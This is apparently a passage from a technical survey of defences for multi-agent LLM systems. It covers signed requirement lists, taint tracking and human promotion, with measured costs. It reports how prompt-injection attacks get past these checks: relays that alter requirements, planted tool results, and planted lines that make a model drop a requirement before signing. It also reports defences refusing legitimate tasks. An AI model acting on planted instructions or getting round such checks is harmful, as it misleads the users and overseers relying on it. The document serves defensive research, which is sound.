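*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when hostile text enters just before signing. In the paper's system, a coordinating agent reads the user's request and passes instructions to two workers. A final agent, the merger, combines the workers' proposals into one decision, such as a payment schedule. A requirement can be lost or changed at each handoff.

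In the signed version, the coordinating agent extracts each mandatory requirement as an exact quotation with a rule that code can test. For example, a rule might limit the sum of two settings. The rest is ordinary code:

1. It discards any item whose quotation doesn't appear in the request.
2. It puts the list into a standard form and computes an HMAC tag over it.
3. It checks the tag when the list arrives.
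4. It tests the final decision against every rule. If the decision breaks one, the merger gets a single chance to correct it, and then the system refuses to act.

Chen and colleagues compared this with an unsigned list that goes through the same rule checks, and with structured JSON that has no checks. They used 48 artificial tasks and counted a decision as unsafe if the system went ahead with it even though it broke a real requirement. The table gives the rates of unsafe decisions for Qwen3-8B, the study's main model.

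| Attack | JSON, no checks | Unsigned list with checks | Signed list with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| A relay changes a requirement | 91.7% | 79.2% | 0% |
| A planted tool result misleads one worker | 64.6% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| A planted tool result misleads the merger | 52.1% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| A planted line in the request, before signing | 79.2% | 41.7% | 37.5% |

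The rate across the middle three attacks fell from 69.4% with JSON to 9.0% with the signed list. Signing explains this improvement only in the attack where the relay changed a requirement. There, the unsigned system tested the decision against the attacker's rule, while the signed system detected the change and refused to act. In the other two attacks, the rule checks accounted for the improvement, and the unsigned list was just as safe.

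The last attack adds one line to the text that the coordinating agent reads. The line withdraws a requirement, rewrites it, or tells the agent to leave it out. Requiring exact quotations doesn't help, because the agent can quote the planted line as part of the request. The unsafe rate with signed lists rose from 14.6% to 37.5% for Qwen3-8B, from 11.1% to 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b, and from 16.7% to 97.2% for gemma-4-12b. In every unsafe case, the list was already wrong when the code signed it.

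Two further tests suggest that extraction is the weak step. When the researchers gave Qwen3-8B a correct list, it made no unsafe decisions, with or without the other attacks. They also replaced the HMAC tags on 832 stored lists with digital signatures, and every check gave the same result. All 129 signed lists from requests with the planted line passed under both methods.

These models are small, and the only commercial model in the study, the low-cost GPT-5.6-luna, attempted just 12 tasks. Larger models may extract requirements more reliably. But the planted lines came from three fixed templates, and an attacker who refined the wording might succeed more often.

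Chen and colleagues then designed checks to run on the list before it is signed. The most effective one looks for words such as "must" and "only" in the request and confirms that the list covers each requirement they introduce. On the recorded runs, the checks blocked all 76 unsafe decisions that followed a planted line. They also refused 45.8% of attack-free requests for Qwen3-8B, 11.1% for gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% for gemma-4-12b.

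Of the 22 refusals for Qwen3-8B, 7 prevented an unsafe decision, 11 affected tasks that would have ended without a decision anyway, and 4 stopped a correct one. The perfect result against the attack is a best case because some of the word lists came from the attack templates.

### What signing was meant to do

No attacker in these experiments forged a tag, so none of these results is a failure of HMAC. Chen and colleagues treat the detection of changed lists as guaranteed by the cryptography and report it only as a check that the software works.

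The tag is still needed because a rule check depends on receiving the correct rules. Without the tag, a relay that changed a requirement caused unsafe decisions in 79.2% of runs.

It is a mistake to build software that treats "valid" as "true" or "allowed". Leong's sandbox, for example, presented each accepted record to the model as a verified memory record. "Verified" correctly describes the tag, but a model could take it as a judgement of the content. Ye and colleagues found that models give weight to a text's description of its own source, so a safer label would state only what the check established, such as "stored by the reader agent".

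### What taint propagation would catch

Propagated labels would stop some of these attacks, provided that the system checks them before acting.

| What happens | Would a propagated label stop it? |
|---|---|
| The agent saves its own summary of a hostile document. | Yes, if the label covers everything in the model's context and persists in storage. |
| A forged tool result asks for a deletion. | Yes, if the system labels that tool's output as untrusted. |
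| A signed record from a tool leads to a permitted deletion. | Yes, if the policy requires a trusted reason for the call as well as a token. |
| The agent rewrites arguments to avoid a text match. | Yes, if the label covers the whole context. |
| A planted line removes a requirement before signing. | Only if the system labels the line separately from the user's text and the whole list inherits the label. |
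| An employee stores a false policy. | No, if the system trusts what employees write. |
| The model misreads an honest request. | No. |

The planted line is hard to catch with taint tracking because a missing requirement has no label. In the tests with a planted line, gpt-oss-20b left the target requirement out of 91.2% of its lists. A tracker that labels each item separately would not flag the remaining items, since they quote the user accurately. A label on the whole list would record the planted line's influence, but it would also make the list untrusted whenever a user forwards an email along with a request, so someone would have to confirm many lists that had not been manipulated.

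In the employee's case, the system could treat each person's statements as untrusted when it answers anyone else. A manager's genuine correction to the expense policy would then have to be promoted to trusted status before colleagues could rely on it. Sharma's sampling is useful here because it doesn't require identifying the lying writer, but it works only while false records are rare.

A model that misreads a request can cause harm even without an attacker. In runs with no attack, gpt-oss-20b made unsafe decisions 11.1% of the time with the signed list and 2.8% with plain JSON. For gemma-4-12b, the rates were 16.7% and 8.3%. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether these differences could be due to chance. They attribute the higher rate for gpt-oss-20b to the rule check, which enforced requirements that the model had extracted incorrectly. All the text in those requests came from the user,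 so a taint tracker would have labelled the incorrect lists as trusted.

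## What each method costs

These defences use computing time and storage on every invoice, including the great majority that contain no attack. They also take up people's time, because engineers have to build and maintain the checks and someone has to deal with the legitimate payments that the checks refuse.

### Making and checking a tag

Yocam and colleagues timed the cryptography in their Model Context Protocol test system over 20,000 repetitions on ordinary hardware. Creating a tag took about 8.3 microseconds (millionths of a second) and verifying it took about 8.7. A call to an extraction tool took about 11,000 microseconds, so creating and verifying one tag added about 0.16%. The tool ran on the same machine as the program that called it. A call across a network would take longer, so the tag would add a smaller percentage.

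The measurements used short strings, and HMAC takes longer on long ones. Its two hashes process a total of four 64-byte blocks for a 50-byte message and 160 for a 10,000-byte invoice, or 40 times as many. Even if the time rose in proportion, creating the invoice's tag would take a third of a millisecond, about 3% of the tool call's time.

### Checking the lineage

Yocam and colleagues also timed the full check that the mediation layer runs before a critical call, using chains of different lengths. The last column of the table shows the increase in checking time from the row above, divided by the number of records added.

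| Records in the chain | Adding a record (µs) | Checking before a call (µs) | Cost of each further record (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7 | 9.5 | |
| 10 | 12.0 | 72.6 | 7.0 |
| 100 | 12.9 | 680 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 10.9 | 6,605 | 6.6 |

The time to check each record barely changes, so the total checking time grows linearly with the length of the chain. Adding a record takes about the same time at any chain length, because the layer only has to list its direct inputs.

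Yocam and colleagues measured the check at 0.073 milliseconds for 10 records, plus 6.7 microseconds for each further record. At that rate, it would take just over 0.1 milliseconds for 15 records, about 0.14 for 20 and 0.34 for 50. They are therefore wrong to write that realistic lineages, with a depth "in the tens", stay well under 0.1 milliseconds. The mistake has little practical importance, since 0.34 milliseconds is only 3% of a tool call.

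A branching lineage can contain many more records than levels. If every record depends on three others, a lineage four levels deep has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 records and takes about 0.28 milliseconds to check. If an agent keeps building new memories on old ones, a lineage could eventually contain thousands of records.

The layer could avoid most of this work, because the labels on a call's direct inputs already summarise everything those inputs were derived from. Walking the whole chain is useful mainly for finding altered or deleted records, and agents can't alter or delete records.

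### The price of a digital signature

Some systems need digital signatures, commonly Ed25519, because host B shouldn't be able to forge host A's messages. *Test results for amd64, hertz, crypto_sign/ed25519* (2026), from the public cryptography benchmark SUPERCOP, lists the fastest version at 159,090 processor cycles on a recent AMD chip, or about 40 microseconds at an assumed 4 GHz. *Test results for amd64, phoenix, crypto_sign/ed25519* (2025), from the same benchmark, lists different software on a similar chip at 223,138 cycles, or about 56 microseconds. Each listing gives a single time and doesn't separate signing from checking, so these numbers are only a rough guide to either.

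Ed25519 is probably more than five times slower than HMAC. SUPERCOP tests heavily optimised code, whereas most of the 8.3 microseconds that Yocam and colleagues measured for HMAC is probably overhead in the test program. At 4 GHz, 8.3 microseconds would be about 33,000 cycles, far more than optimised code needs to hash a few short blocks. Either operation is still quick next to an 11-millisecond tool call.

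A full HMAC-SHA256 tag takes 32 bytes. An Ed25519 signature takes 64 bytes and its public key takes 32, according to the source code of rscrypto, a Rust cryptography library. For 20 segments, the signatures take 640 more bytes than the tags.

### Tracking instructions, messages or values

The overhead of taint tracking depends mostly on the size of the labeled pieces of data. The trackers with the highest overhead follow a program's machine instructions and update a label every time the program moves or combines data. *HardTaint* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites overheads of 400% to 3,000% from earlier work, which means a program takes 5 to 31 times as long to run.

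The overhead varies widely between programs. In the same study, the overhead of a software tracker called SelectiveTaint averaged 547%, but it was 13% for the web server nginx and 1,773% for a video encoder. An agent spends much of its time waiting for models and networks, so its overhead would probably be closer to the web server's.

HardTaint reduces the average overhead to 9%. It uses the processor's tracing hardware to record a few essential values and sends them to a second machine, which computes the labels. Results arrive about 0.6 seconds after the recording ends. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this delay makes it a poor fit where security depends on immediate results. A payment service could wait 0.6 seconds, but it would need the second machine and a fast link to it. It would still have no instruction-level labels for a model that runs on a provider's computers.

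Tracking between hosts also adds labels to the network traffic. Taint-Exchange's bitmap needs one bit per byte of data plus the fixed 9 bytes, so a 10,000-byte message grows by 1,259 bytes, or about 13%. Engineers may also have to adapt a distributed tracker whenever the platform under it changes. *Scalable and Cost-effective Data Flow Analysis for Distributed Software* describes this work as time-consuming and sometimes infeasible.

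CaMeL and FIDES avoid this overhead by labelling only the values an agent handles, such as a supplier's name or an account number. Joining a few labels at each step takes very little computation. Their main overhead is extra calls to a language model. In the invoice program, an isolated model has to find the amount and the account number, which adds two calls. An ordinary agent wouldn't need them because it reads the invoice itself.

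Auditing a finished run also requires model calls. Cai and colleagues report that NeuroTaint adds an average of 0.25 seconds per execution and uses an average of 457 tokens for each question about whether a text changed the agent's decision.

### Tasks that the agent no longer finishes

A tracker can also make an agent complete fewer tasks. The original tests of FIDES used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with no attack. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. The last column is for the basic tracker, which keeps one label for the whole conversation.

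| Tasks | No defence | FIDES, policy checks off | FIDES, policy checks on | Basic tracker, policy checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 63.5 | 59.0 | 37.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 50.0 | 41.0 | 73.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 65.0 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 63.8 | 47.6 | 20.0 |

FIDES did better than the basic tracker on everything except travel, where the policy allowed many tools to run even after the agent had read untrusted text.

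Most of FIDES's losses came from the model's trouble working with variable names in place of the text, not from refused calls. In banking, completion fell by 34 points with the checks off and by another 12.5 with them on. The model sometimes confused the variables or opened one it didn't need. A better model should reduce this part of the loss, and the reasoning model o1 completed 68% of the travel tasks with FIDES, compared with GPT-4o's 41%.

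The policy was designed to produce some of these refusals. In 44% of the banking tasks, the agent's actions depend on what it reads, for example when a user asks it to follow payment instructions in a file. A policy that forbids untrusted text from triggering payments has to refuse such a task unless a person steps in. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports a similar problem with an agent that applies some of CaMeL's policies to AgentDojo's banking tasks. Some kinds of task worked only after the researchers relaxed the defences, though their language requires the programmer to write each relaxation explicitly.

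CaMeL also needs detailed tool descriptions, because its planning model has to write code for a tool's output before seeing it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that CaMeL performed reasonably only after the full format of each tool's result was added to its description, which CaMeL's original developers also had to do. For the extraction tool, this means listing every field in the result and its type. The paper describes adding the formats as a modest, one-time job, although someone has to update the description if the tool's output changes.

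### Counting approvals

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) say that defences such as FIDES and CaMeL reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, and they acknowledge that such defences also use more tokens. But they argue that the usual comparison is unfair. Many commercial agents ask a person to approve any consequential action. Benchmarks score the undefended agent as if someone had granted every approval, and FIDES as if nobody were available to grant any.

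They therefore counted how many approvals each agent needed. The ordinary agent asked before every consequential call, while the others asked only when a call broke the policy. The results are for OpenAI's o3-mini.

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approval | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic tracker | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
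| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | About 17 |

PRUDENTIA is a version of FIDES that gives the model the labels and policies so it can plan around likely refusals. On this measure, taint tracking saves work. The argument is convincing for a company whose employees already approve every payment, but a company that lets its agent make payments without approval would see only the new interruptions.

The approval count leaves out failed tasks, so an agent can get a lower count by failing the tasks that would have needed the most approvals. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES 36.8, but PRUDENTIA also completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). Several members of the PRUDENTIA team had also worked on FIDES, so an independent replication would be useful.

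Kolluri and colleagues also tested PRUDENTIA on WASP, a benchmark in which agents comment or vote on simulated GitLab and Reddit pages that contain planted instructions. With all four models, PRUDENTIA needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the undefended agent, because the planted text could no longer distract it. PRUDENTIA took between 11% fewer and 13% more turns. WASP is close to a best case for PRUDENTIA because commenting on a post never requires the agent to obey what the post says.

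How much work an agent completes also depends on what it does after a refusal. *APPA* (2026) presents an agent that tries to recover when a policy blocks it, using suggested remedies and separate branches for parts of a task. On one of its benchmarks, task completion fell to 35.0% without the remedies and to 56.5% without the branches. No attack succeeded in either case, so the only loss was in useful work.

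APPA's evaluation excludes AgentDojo because current frontier models resist its planted instructions without any defence. A company testing a defence with such a model on that benchmark would see the defence's drawbacks and almost none of its benefit. The attacks in APPA's own tests were more effective, succeeding 30.0% to 39.5% of the time against comparison agents without the restrictions.

### Three tasks and one promotion

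Yocam and colleagues tested how much blocked work promotion can recover. They gave their system three legitimate tasks that each needed a critical call, such as an authorised payment that used an invoice number read from an image.

| | Legitimate tasks completed | Attack through the same kind of source |
|---|---|---|
| Without promotion | 2 of 3 (67%) | Blocked |
| With promotion | 3 of 3 (100%) | Blocked |

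The layer blocked the payment because the invoice number came from an extraction tool. The payment went through after an authorised promotion marked the number as trusted.

Three tasks are very little evidence of how often promotion would work in practice. If they had been a random sample of a company's work, three successes out of three would be compatible with a true completion rate as low as 29% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). But the researchers chose the tasks rather than sampling them at random. The 67% figure also depends on that choice, and would be 0% for a company whose payments all start from emailed invoices.

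The attack stayed blocked because the attacker couldn't request a promotion. The test didn't include a person who could be tricked into granting one.

A careless promotion can permit much more than the employee intends. Suppose the extraction tool returns the whole invoice as one record, including a hidden instruction to email the company's supplier list to a stranger. An employee promotes the record because the agent needs the invoice number. In the published procedure, a promotion removes the source from the list of untrusted influences on that agent's context, and the removal isn't limited to one action. The layer would then no longer treat the invoice as an untrusted influence on a later email call, so the hidden instruction could succeed if nothing else in the call was untrusted. A safer promotion would cover only the invoice number and a single payment.

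However, smaller promotions require more decisions. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email that lists ten jobs. Approving each action takes ten decisions. Marking the whole email as trusted takes one, but that decision also covers any job a stranger has added to the list.

### Storage and upkeep

A tagged message includes its own evidence, so host B needs to store only its keys and a list of recently used identifiers. A ledger must keep a record of every segment for as long as anything may depend on it. Assuming 2,000 bytes of text and 200 bytes of other fields per record, 20 records with their tags take about 45 kilobytes, so a thousand invoices of this size would need only about 45 megabytes.

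The ledger's contents are a bigger concern than its size. In Yocam and colleagues' design, the ledger keeps the text of each tool result, so the company has another store of confidential emails and invoices to protect. Deleting old entries is also complicated, because the layer blocks any critical call whose lineage it can't fully resolve. If the company deletes an invoice after a year, an agent could no longer use a note derived from it to make a payment.

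The design also keeps the ledger in memory and generates a new key each time the server process starts, so after a restart the server could not resolve earlier references or verify earlier tags. That may be acceptable for a task that takes a minute, but an agent that waits overnight for a manager's approval needs a ledger and key that survive a restart.

Yocam and colleagues describe the software as a few lines of code around a standard HMAC library. The hard part is connecting every tool to that code and keeping the lists of untrusted sources and critical tools up to date. FIDES needs similar work, and its developers wrote wrapper functions to label the separate fields of a tool's results.

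Signing requires a company to issue and replace keys. The company also needs someone to respond when a check starts rejecting genuine data, as Anthropic's check did in January 2026.

### A budget for one invoice

Suppose the company processes 1,000 invoices a month using three services: the reader agent on host A, a supplier database and the payment service on host B. Suppose also that each invoice produces a chain of 20 segments (12 tool results and 8 model messages), that the supplier database and the payment service each verify all 20 tags, that a model call takes two seconds, and that an employee needs one minute to consider a promotion.

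Without defences, the 12 tool calls would take about 0.13 seconds at the measured 11 milliseconds each, and the 8 model calls would take 16 seconds. The table shows what the defences add.

| Added work | Calculation | Time per invoice | Source of the unit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating tagged records | 20 × 12 µs | 0.24 ms | Measured |
| Verifying tags at two services | 40 × 8.7 µs | 0.35 ms | Measured |
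| Checking the lineage before payment | 20 records | 0.14 ms | Estimated from measurements |
| Isolated model calls to read the invoice | 2 × 2 s | 4 s | Assumed |
| One promotion | 1 × 60 s | 60 s | Assumed |

The first three rows total 0.73 milliseconds. If the company replaced HMAC with Ed25519, at an assumed 40 microseconds per operation, the 60 operations would take 2.4 milliseconds, which is also too short to notice. The two model calls take over 5,000 times as long as all the HMAC work, and the promotion takes about 80,000 times as long. The assumed times could be badly wrong without changing this ranking.

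Over a month, the HMAC work adds less than a second of computing time, and the isolated model calls add about 67 minutes of waiting. Promotions take nearly 17 hours of an employee's time if every invoice needs one, or 1.7 hours if the payment service sends money only to the account on file and refers one invoice in ten to an employee.

Engineering can take as much time as the promotions. If the system takes 15 eight-hour days to build and a day a month to maintain, engineering averages 18 hours a month over the first year. At 1,000 invoices a month, that is slightly more than the time spent on promotions if every invoice needs one, and over ten times as much if only one in ten does. At 10,000 invoices a month, promoting every one would take 167 hours, while engineering time would stay about the same.

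The largest saving therefore comes from sending fewer invoices to a person. To do that safely, engineers have to label the supplier, amount and account separately and write a policy for each, which adds to the work of connecting each new tool.
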